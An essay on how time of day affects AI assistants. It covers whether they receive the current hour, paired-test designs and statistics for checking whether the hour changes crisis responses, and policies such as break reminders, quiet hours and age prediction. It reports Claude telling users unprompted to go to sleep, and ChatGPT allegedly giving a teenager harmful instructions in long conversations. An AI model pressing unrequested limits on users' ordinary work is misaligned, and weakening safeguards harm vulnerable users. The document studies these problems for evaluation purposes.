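Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts. The prompt of 9 November 2026 in its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a placeholder named currentDateTime, which helps Claude judge how out of date its knowledge might be. The name suggests a clock time, but the software may fill in only a date. *System Prompts*, an earlier version of Anthropic's page on its system prompts, includes a prompt with the same placeholder, but its introduction lists "the current date" among the information Claude receives at the start of every conversation. An unofficial copy of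 the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt, which alespignaNT (2026) posted in *System Prompt*, gives the weekday and date but no hour.

This doesn't establish what Claude receives in a particular chat. For each current model, Anthropic now publishes only the version of the prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

A copy of xAI's Grok 3 prompt on the Chinese developer site Volcengine is similarly ambiguous, because the placeholder after "the current date" is named "time".

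OpenAI and Google did not publish the system prompts of their leading assistants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), so most evidence about those prompts comes from users' experiments. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print the summary of past conversations that it receives at the start of a new chat. The output included the line "User's local hour is currently 6" (quoted in Schneier, *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, 2025).

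ChatGPT therefore received the hour in at least some chats that year. The summary was available only to paying users who let ChatGPT refer to their chat history, and by July 2025 a reader of Schneier's article reported that ChatGPT would not print it. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still receives the hour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* says that voice conversations use the device's or browser's time zone to interpret words such as "today". On OpenAI's forum, Sleeswijk complained in *Give ChatGPT access to the current local time for smarter planning* that ChatGPT doesn't reliably have access to the local time. The reply pointed to the voice feature and promised nothing more.

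A company's app and its API, the connection that developers and most testers use, can also differ in whether they give the correct time. In *importance of time information in gemini and current time handling*, the developer tanaikech (2025) found that the Gemini app gave the correct time for all three test prompts. But a Gemini model reached through the API at 1:47 p.m. on 6 June 2025 answered that it was 12:08 p.m. on 16 May 2024.

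An evaluator who uses an API may therefore have to add the line stating the time that the app would supply. But the API may already supply a date. Willison (2025) found that GPT-5 could state the date through OpenAI's API although he had not provided it. If an evaluator writes a different date into the prompt, the model receives two conflicting dates, and its response may reflect the conflict.

### Whether models use the time they receive

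Models often make poor use of information about time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models' decisions to use a tool matched people's sense of time, such as when deciding whether something looked up earlier is still current. In the main experiments, the models had to work out the elapsed time from timestamps. When the models were given the elapsed time, most models' decisions came no closer to people's, and the few that improved did so by at most 4%, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain most of the problem.

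Models can also stop using a time that came up earlier. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could keep to one historical period over a series of questions. Unless the questions repeated the period, the models often went back to answering about the present day, even when they had learned the right facts. When they had to build on their own earlier answers, they almost never got a whole series right. A model might similarly stop taking into account an hour that a user mentioned once, 30 messages earlier, though the study didn't test clock times.

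A model also does not directly experience the pauses between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes it as on standby until the next message arrives. It could estimate the length of a pause from the length of that message, but the estimate would be far too high if someone pasted in a long document.

These studies cover facts, tool use and elapsed time, not distressed messages. They make it plausible that a model would ignore a timestamp, but a model that handles dates badly could still react to "3 a.m." in a distressed message because of how people use the phrase in its training data.

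### Three paired comparisons

The evaluator starts with a set of conversations and makes two versions of each, which differ in only one respect. Three such comparisons separate the main ways in which lateness could affect a response:

| Comparison | What changes | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The system prompt gives the time as 3:10 p.m. or 3:10 a.m. | The model reacts to an hour that the user never mentioned |
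| User's mention | The user writes "it's 3 p.m." or "it's 3 a.m.", and the system prompt gives no hour | The model reacts to the hour when the user brings it up |
| Exhaustion | The user writes that they have been awake for 20 hours, or a neutral sentence of similar length, and nothing gives the time | The model reacts to the user's condition |

The evaluator should keep the date the same in the timestamp comparison, because moving from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. could also change the weekday. The evaluator should also leave out conversations that would contradict one of the times, such as one where the user has just come back from lunch.

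A message such as "it's 3 a.m. and I can't sleep" mixes the second comparison with the third. If the model responds more carefully to it than to a message with neither detail, the cause could be the hour, the sleeplessness or both. The evaluator can separate them by writing four versions of the message: one with both details, one with only the hour, one with only the sleeplessness, and one with neither.

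If a model's answers change when users show signs of exhaustion but not when the timestamp changes, its developer can find the relevant failures by adding tired users to the test set, without simulating the clock. If the answers do change with the timestamp, tests that omit it could give inaccurate results about how the product behaves at night.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording can also alter a model's response. The evaluator therefore needs a control that changes the text without changing its meaning much, such as replacing 2:10 p.m. with 3:10 p.m. If that changes the answers as much as replacing 2:10 p.m. with 3:10 a.m. does, the model is probably reacting to small changes in the text rather than to nighttime.

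Graders should not see which time the model received, because a model grader might judge the same words more strictly if it is told the time was 3 a.m. But without the time, graders may misjudge advice whose usefulness depends on the hour. The evaluator could grade every response twice, once with the time hidden and once with it shown, and report both results.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs the timestamp comparison on 500 acute-risk conversations, with one response to each version:

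| | Passes at 3:10 a.m. | Fails at 3:10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at 3:10 p.m. | 435 | 30 |
| Fails at 3:10 p.m. | 15 | 20 |

The failure rate is 7% in the afternoon and 10% at night. In 455 pairs the result is the same at both times, so those pairs can't show which time is worse. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 45. If the time made no difference, about half of those should fail only at night. With b for failures only at night and c for failures only by day, the statistic is:

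(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

This corresponds to an approximate p-value of 0.025, meaning that an imbalance at least this large would occur about 2.5% of the time if the hour had no effect. An exact calculation, which treats the 45 pairs like coin tosses, gives 0.036.

The estimated effect is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 5.6. The true effect could therefore be trivial or almost as large as the afternoon failure rate. If the rates in the table were exactly right, a repeat with 500 new conversations would have about a 60% chance of reaching p < 0.05. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 780 conversations.

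Pairing still greatly reduces the number of conversations needed. With these same failure rates, an evaluator comparing two unrelated sets would need about 1,350 conversations in each. Ignoring the pairing in the example and treating the results as 1,000 separate conversations would raise the p-value to about 0.09.

A result of "no significant difference" can also mislead. If 20 conversations failed only at night and 20 only by day, the best estimate of the difference would be zero, but a true difference of up to about 2.5 points in either direction would still be plausible.

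### Repeated samples and many comparisons

A model can pass once and fail once on exactly the same text. If every conversation had a 5% chance of failure at any hour, about 48 of 500 pairs would have one pass and one fail. The evidence of an effect in the example is therefore the imbalance between 30 and 15, not the total of 45 mismatched pairs. The evaluator still can't tell which of the 30 night-time failures the timestamp caused.

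Sampling several responses to each version of a conversation makes the estimated difference more precise. Suppose each conversation has a 5% chance of failure when the stated time is in the day and an 8% chance when it is at night. Over 500 conversations, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points with one response per version and about 0.5 with ten. The analyst should calculate the difference within each conversation and then average the 500 differences. Counting the responses as 5,000 independent pairs would overstate the evidence if the hour matters more in some conversations than in others.

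Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of simulated user and chatbot three times because the outputs vary. Three runs are reasonable for averages over many users, but a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of not appearing in any of the three. Testing whether the hour affects one particular conversation would require far more runs.

An evaluator who runs all three comparisons on four models and five kinds of conversation has 60 results. About three of them will have p-values below 0.05 even if the stated time has no effect. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0008 for 60. The result in the worked example would not be significant even at the threshold for three tests, 0.017.

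A better plan is to choose one main comparison and one outcome before collecting data, treat the other results as leads, and test the most promising ones on new conversations.

### Clock time and session length

A conversation that reaches 3 a.m. may have started at 10 p.m., so late conversations could also be long ones, and length probably affects a model's answers too. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. When OpenAI later tested this over 40 turns, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses on suicide and self-harm as the number of earlier messages increased, while the October version was more stable. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot because longer ones were more likely to drift from the intended tone.

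In the 2026 SIM-VAIL tests, concerning behaviour increased over conversations with a median of eight turns. This shows that the problem can begin early, but eight turns is a short conversation for someone who stays up half the night. Anthropic's December 2025 results covered about 15 turns, according to Morrin and colleagues, but Anthropic reported overall scores and not how they changed from turn to turn.

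A model can appear to fail more often at night only because night-time conversations are longer. Suppose a model fails in 2% of short acute-risk conversations and 8% of long ones, whatever the hour. If 10% of daytime conversations and 30% of night-time ones are long, the failure rate is 2.6% by day and 3.8% at night. An analyst who compared day with night without accounting for length would find the model almost one and a half times as likely to fail at night.

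The paired test avoids this error because both versions of a conversation have the same length. But if all the test conversations are short, the test will miss a model that reacts to the hour only after many messages. To detect such a model, the evaluator can prepare four versions of each conversation, short and long, each with an afternoon and a night-time timestamp. The evaluator can then check whether the answers differ more between afternoon and night in the long versions than in the short ones.

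Shortening a conversation by deleting its first 40 messages also removes what the user revealed in them, so the model may fail because it lacks information. Adding 40 harmless messages about another subject changes the length with less effect on the information the model has about the user's distress. Neither method reproduces a real conversation in which the model has gradually come to agree with a false belief, so the evaluator would also need some long conversations from actual use.

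According to Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic may append a reminder to the user's message to help the model keep to its instructions in long conversations. Someone who tests Claude through the API without adding that reminder may get worse results in long conversations than users of the app do.

One of the deaths that Morrin and colleagues describe is the suicide of a 16-year-old in California in April 2025. It followed months of conversations with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly gave him harmful instructions towards the end. Their account supports testing long histories, but it isn't evidence about conversations at night because it doesn't give the hour of any of these conversations.

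The timestamp can also become outdated during a long conversation. If the software supplies the time only when a conversation begins, a user who starts at 10 p.m. will still have that time in the prompt at 3 a.m. An evaluator could test whether this changes the model's answers by comparing two versions of a long conversation, one that keeps the 10 p.m. timestamp and one that updates it to 3 a.m.

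## Whether an assistant should act on the hour

An assistant that receives the correct time could respond differently at night, for example by asking more readily whether someone is safe. Time-conditioned behaviour is any difference in an assistant's responses or features that is triggered by the time of day. Its value depends on how much the assistant can infer about the user from the hour, and on what happens to the user if that inference is wrong.

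### What the hour reveals about one user

In the donated ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 195 of 766 participants (25.5%) had at least moderate symptoms of depression. These participants had 14.2% of their conversations between 23:00 and 04:59, compared with 9.7% for the others. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, turns these figures into the chance that a night-time conversation comes from someone with such symptoms:

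Odds = (195 / 571) × (14.2 / 9.7) = 0.34 × 1.46 = 0.50

Odds of 0.50 are a probability of about 33%.

Counting people gives the same result. If someone picked one conversation at random from each participant, the conversation would be a night-time one for about 28 of the 195 people with symptoms and 55 of the other 571. A system that treated every night-time writer as depressed would be wrong about two in three of them and would miss 167 of the 195 people with symptoms.

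At its default setting, Sehgal and colleagues' best language-based model found 49% of the people with symptoms, and 34% of the people it flagged had them. The researchers judged this insufficient for screening. Flagging people by the hour alone is no more precise and finds far fewer of those with symptoms.

The 33% estimate assumes that the chance of any one conversation happening at night equals the average share of conversations at night. It also relies on the 25.5% from paid survey participants, who may not resemble other users. If only 15% of an assistant's users had such symptoms, the estimate for a night-time conversation would be about 21%.

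Several late-night conversations are weaker evidence than they seem. Multiplying by 1.46 for each of five night-time conversations would raise the probability to about 70%, but this is valid only if the five are independent. A nurse on night shifts could have all five in a week for the same harmless reason.

Suicidal planning is much rarer than depression, so most night-time users would show no sign of it even if it rose steeply at night. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of such planning. If these signs increased at night as much as suicide risk per person awake, which is roughly five times as high, about 0.78% of night-time users, or 78 in 10,000, would show them.

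Even this is probably too high, since emotional wellbeing conversations on Copilot rose by only about half at night. The 0.15% also covers a week of use rather than a single night. For one in ten night-time users to show these signs, the signs would have to be 67 times as common at night as on average.

Still, 0.78% of ten million night-time users would be 78,000 people. A measure that causes the other 99% almost no trouble could be worthwhile, but one that inconveniences them needs good evidence that it helps.

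### Four kinds of time-conditioned behaviour

| Behaviour | Possible benefit | Who gets it unnecessarily | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering help that is open now | The user doesn't waste a call on a closed service | Hardly anyone, if the user has asked for help or is clearly in distress | Low, if the assistant always includes an all-night service |
| Asking more readily how someone is | The assistant follows up a vague hint | Most of the people it asks | Low for one question, higher if it asks every night |
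| Suggesting a break or sleep | The user may stop sooner | People who are working, or awake for good reason | Annoyance, or a feeling of being sent away |
| Restricting content or access | The user may avoid a harmful conversation and sleep more | Everyone who writes in those hours | High, if the user has no other help they would accept |

An assistant has the best reason to act on the hour when it recommends services that are open now, because this requires no guess about the user's state of mind. It can tell from the user's words that they need help, and it uses the hour only to choose which services to suggest. If it has the wrong time zone or outdated opening hours, it may recommend a closed service, so it should also list one that never closes, such as the American 988 line.

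A phone number may not be enough, however. More than half of the 53 people whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed about using a chatbot in a crisis had never tried a helpline. They cite earlier research showing that few people follow up a hotline referral that appears without context. They conclude that a responsible response should leave the user more prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting another person, while reducing the danger of a harmful one. At 3 a.m. an assistant could explain what happens on a helpline call, or help write a message for a friend to read in the morning.

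Asking more readily how someone is requires a guess, but a cheap one. Suppose B is the benefit of asking a person who is at risk, C is the cost of asking one who isn't, and p is the probability that the user is at risk. Asking is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If acting when needed does 99 times as much good as acting needlessly does harm, the threshold for acting is a 1% probability that action is needed. The hour may change that probability, but it doesn't obviously change the amount of good or harm. An assistant should therefore treat the hour as one more piece of evidence and keep the same threshold at night.

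As evidence of risk, the hour would seldom change whether the assistant asks. Suppose the assistant asks when the probability that a message comes from someone at risk is above roughly 1%, and that this probability is twice as high at night as during the day. The hour would then matter only for messages with a daytime probability between roughly 0.5% and 1%, which the assistant would ask about only at night.

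Even the factor of two may count the same evidence twice. If a user writes that they are exhausted and everyone else is asleep, the message already contains much of what the hour would suggest. A developer would need to know how much more often night-time messages come from people at risk than daytime messages with the same wording, and nobody has published that figure.

### Break reminders and bedtime prompts

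Existing rules on reminders depend on how long someone has been using a service, whatever the time of day. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechInformed. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires operators to remind users to take a break if they know the users are minors.

New York's rule for AI companions, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), covers users of all ages. It requires only a notice that they are not communicating with a human and does not require a suggestion to stop. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) lists the rule as effective from 5 November 2025.

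*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, study tools and question-answering services are exempt unless they offer such interaction, so much of what people do with a general assistant probably falls outside the rules.

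Two law firms' documents differ on which users the Chinese reminder covers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has it in a separate sentence that covers all users. The translation is the better guide, since Latham & Watkins' document is a summary.

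OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*, 2025). A year later it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra protections for users under 18. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) gives the timing of the reminders in the teen version.

| Rule or product | Users | When the reminder appears | Message |
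|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | At least every 3 hours of continuing use | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | Everyone | At the start, but no more than once a day, and at least every 3 hours of continuing use | You are not communicating with a human |
| China | Everyone | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Watch how long you spend |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Users who are, or seem to be, under 18 | After 90 minutes of use within 3 hours | Take a break |

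A 16-year-old in California who starts chatting with an AI companion should get a break reminder within three hours, whether the chat starts at 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. Someone who wakes at 3 a.m. and writes for twenty minutes gets no reminder under any of these rules.

Session length has practical advantages as a trigger. The software doesn't need to know the user's time zone, and a night-shift worker gets the same treatment as anyone else. Length also has more evidence to support it, since in the SIM-VAIL tests concerning responses became more common as conversations went on. It misses short conversations about an emergency, but a break reminder would be the wrong response to those.

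Anthropic's Claude has also urged users to sleep, apparently without any such rule. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people described this on Reddit over several months. Some thought it considerate, while others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user reported being told to sleep at around 8:30 a.m.

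An Anthropic employee called the behaviour "a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following a hidden instruction, or wrapping up because the conversation was nearing the maximum length it could process. Nobody had established the cause. If the messages come from training data, giving Claude the correct time might improve their timing, but might also make them more frequent at night.

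There is little evidence on whether any of these prompts help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cites research on learning to support its study features, but no study of whether break reminders shorten sessions or improve sleep. Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reports that the reminders for teenagers will appear more often and emphasise that nobody has to answer an AI immediately. That wording could reduce the pressure to reply, but showing the reminders more often could teach people to ignore them. Sehgal and colleagues warn of this effect for messages that recommend mental-health resources.

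The closest positive evidence concerns prompts that respond to content. Ajmani and colleagues cite an experiment on the social network Tumblr that offered a short self-help exercise to people who searched for terms such as self-harm or suicide, and the exercise reduced self-hate. This suggests that a well-chosen message at the right moment can help, but the search term, not the hour, triggered the exercise, and the exercise offered much more than advice to stop.

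A company could test a bedtime prompt by showing it to a random half of the adults still writing after midnight. If 30% of sessions ended within ten minutes without the prompt and 33% with it, the company would need about 3,800 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also ask people how they slept, because someone who closes ChatGPT may open another app.

### Restricting content or access at certain hours

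Quiet hours are the clearest example of restricting access by the clock. In ChatGPT, a parent can set one period during which a linked teenager's account doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, quiet hours are off by default. The teenager can't change them while the accounts are linked, but can unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent. In August 2026, OpenAI also began letting teenagers set quiet hours for themselves.

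Letting families set the hours when a teenager can use an assistant avoids some of the problems of a rule for everyone, because each family can choose hours that fit its routine. A teenager who would otherwise chat until 2 a.m. may also sleep more, which would matter if poor sleep contributes to suicidal thoughts the next day.

A teenager in crisis at 2 a.m. can't write to ChatGPT during quiet hours, and the help page mentions no exception for emergencies. Quiet hours also disable a safeguard, because OpenAI alerts parents to possible self-harm after its software detects worrying messages and trained reviewers check them, and a blocked teenager can't send any. The teenager may instead wake a parent, call a helpline, or turn to a chatbot with fewer protections. Whether quiet hours make such a night safer depends largely on which of these happens most often. At a minimum, the blocked screen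 should show an emergency number and an all-night helpline.

OpenAI also uses the time of day to estimate users' ages. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the times when someone is typically active as one signal, along with the age of the account, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, still includes times of day. OpenAI doesn't explain in either document which hours suggest that a user is young or how much weight it gives them.

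The effect can be large and applies at all hours. If the system classifies an adult as a teenager, it moves them to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as violent or sexual role play and, according to the January announcement, depictions of self-harm. When the age prediction is uncertain, the system defaults to this more protective version. The adult can leave it by submitting a selfie or an official identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company.

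Using the hour to predict age is easier to defend than using it to guess who is depressed, because age can be checked and a misclassified user can correct the error. But it would still be unfair if night workers had to prove their age more often than other adults. OpenAI could check for this by comparing how often verification overturns the prediction for people with different active hours. It would also have to count adults who never verify, since someone who doesn't want to send a selfie may accept the restrictions instead.

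*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues*, the study of abusive messages, goes further and proposes restrictions for everyone. It suggests slightly stricter filters between midnight and 6 a.m. and in the evening, along with warnings before a conversation starts, an extra confirmation for sensitive topics, calming prompts and mild limits on how many messages people can send. Services would relax these measures in the morning and daytime to keep the chatbot convenient.

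The proposal's aim of using the most intrusive measures where they do the most good is reasonable, but the flaws in the study's figures leave the timetable without good support. The paper even advises monitoring abusive messages to ChatGPT in the afternoon, part of the period when it would relax the safeguards. A message limit could also interrupt someone describing a crisis in many short messages.

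Relaxing safeguards by day could do more harm than stricter night-time rules prevent. The assistant in the earlier example has 300 acute-risk conversations at night and 1,350 by day, and it fails in 5% of them at both times, or 82.5 times a day on average. If stricter rules halved the night-time failure rate, they would prevent 7.5 failures. If relaxed rules raised the daytime rate to 6%, they would add 13.5, bringing the total to 88.5. The total would be higher than before if the daytime rate rose above about 5.6%.

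### Fairness, privacy and paternalism

A rule that applies only at night would mostly affect people who are regularly awake then, such as night-shift workers, parents of newborns, people caring for a sick relative and people with insomnia. One Character.AI user told 404 Media that they used the app to unwind in the evening, or in the very early morning when they woke a few hours before work. Repeated questions about their safety would probably annoy this person and might drive them to another service.

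People with symptoms of depression have a larger share of their conversations at night than other people do, so night-time restrictions would also affect them more. A supportive feature would reach them more often too, which is an argument for offering help at night instead of restrictions.

Errors in the local time add to the unfairness. If a company applied a rule for 23:00 to 04:59 Eastern time to the whole United States, the rule would run from 20:00 to 01:59 in California. The local time could also be wrong for travellers and people who use software that hides their location.

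The effect on privacy depends on how the company uses the time. Software that chooses an open helpline needs only the user's country or region and the local time, and it can discard both afterwards. Software that judges whether someone is unusually active at night must keep a history of their activity, which can reveal when they sleep and work and whether their routine has recently changed. Drawing conclusions about mental health from that history is more intrusive than keeping an ordinary access log. Sehgal and colleagues reject silent screening of private histories even when it uses people's own words, which are stronger evidence than the hour.

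Bedtime reminders can seem paternalistic, since adults can decide for themselves when to sleep. A defender of reminders could reply that tired people sometimes make choices they later regret, and that a reminder leaves them free to carry on. This is a fair defence of a message that people can dismiss and turn off, but it doesn't justify blocking an adult's account. An assistant could instead let adults set a bedtime reminder or quiet hours in advance. People who want help keeping to a routine would get it, and the company wouldn't have to guess who they are.

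Bedtime prompts carry an additional risk for people in distress. About a quarter of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to a chatbot partly because they feared being a burden to others. If such a person describes a crisis and the assistant suggests getting some rest, they may conclude that they are unwelcome with the assistant too. Rest can be good advice, but the assistant should first find out whether the person is safe.

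### Acting on what the user says

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by deciding from the conversation whether to help, and using the hour only to decide which help to offer. A user who writes that they can't go on should get the same concern at 3 p.m. as at 3 a.m., and a user who asks for a spreadsheet formula at 3 a.m. should get the formula.

Several existing safeguards respond to signs of distress or danger, whatever the hour. California's law requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. China's measures require providers to step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly in danger. In September 2025, OpenAI was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

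The main objection is that people don't always say how they feel. Someone in danger may ask only a practical question, and an assistant that waits for a clear statement will miss them. The hour can't identify them, because most people who ask the same question at the same hour aren't in danger. Earlier messages in the conversation are better evidence. Sehgal and colleagues suggest responding when someone discloses unusually more than they normally do, which could reveal a change that no single message shows. The assistant would need the user's history for this, which raises the privacy concern, so users should be able to refuse its use.

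The hour matters for safeguards that rely on other people. OpenAI's parental alerts need a trained reviewer to be on duty and then a parent to notice a text, email or phone notification. A parent who would see an alert within minutes at 7 p.m. may not see one sent at 3 a.m. until breakfast. Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name one person for ChatGPT to notify about a serious suicide risk, has the same weakness if that person is asleep. A company could keep enough reviewers on duty overnight and let families choose an alert that rings loudly. These changes would make help faster at night without treating the user differently.

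Knowing the hour can also improve practical answers outside a crisis. If a user asks at midnight where to collect a prescription, the assistant can look for a pharmacy that is open. If it doesn't know the local time, it can give the opening hours and let the user check, which takes little effort.

### Testing rules that depend on the clock

An assistant that behaves differently at different hours has more versions to test. Suppose it has separate day and night rules, a study mode that can be on or off, and different protections for adults and teenagers. That makes eight combinations, so running a 1,000-conversation test on all of them takes 8,000 conversations. Each further two-way setting doubles the number.

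ChatGPT's Study Hours show why some of these combinations matter. During the chosen hours, new conversations start in a mode that responds to schoolwork with guiding questions instead of quick answers. Guiding questions are useful for algebra homework, but could be a poor response if a teenager starts with algebra and then mentions wanting to die. An evaluator should check this case during Study Hours, because tests run only at other times would miss the problem.

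Evaluators can use the paired tests described earlier, but here they should expect some answers to differ. They should check that the intended difference appears and that nothing else gets worse. For example, if the assistant names an open clinic at night, it should still ask about safety as often as it does during the day.

Mistakes are especially likely when one rule replaces another. For a rule that starts at 23:00, evaluators should test 22:59, 23:00, and a conversation that continues past the change. They should also test a missing time, a time zone the user has just left, and the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. For quiet hours, the important case is a teenager halfway through describing a crisis when the block begins.

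A deployment replay reruns old conversations with a new model to predict its failures. If the new model has a night-time rule but the test software runs every conversation under daytime settings, the predictions for night-time conversations will be based on a version those users never see. To avoid this, the company would have to restore the user's local time for each conversation and apply the rule for that hour.

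Giving an assistant different rules at night can also make its failure rate differ between night and day, even if the night-time rule improves the assistant. This can force evaluators to weight results by hour when they didn't need to before. They then need enough night-time conversations to measure the new rate, and a reasonable estimate of how many acute-risk conversations happen under each rule.
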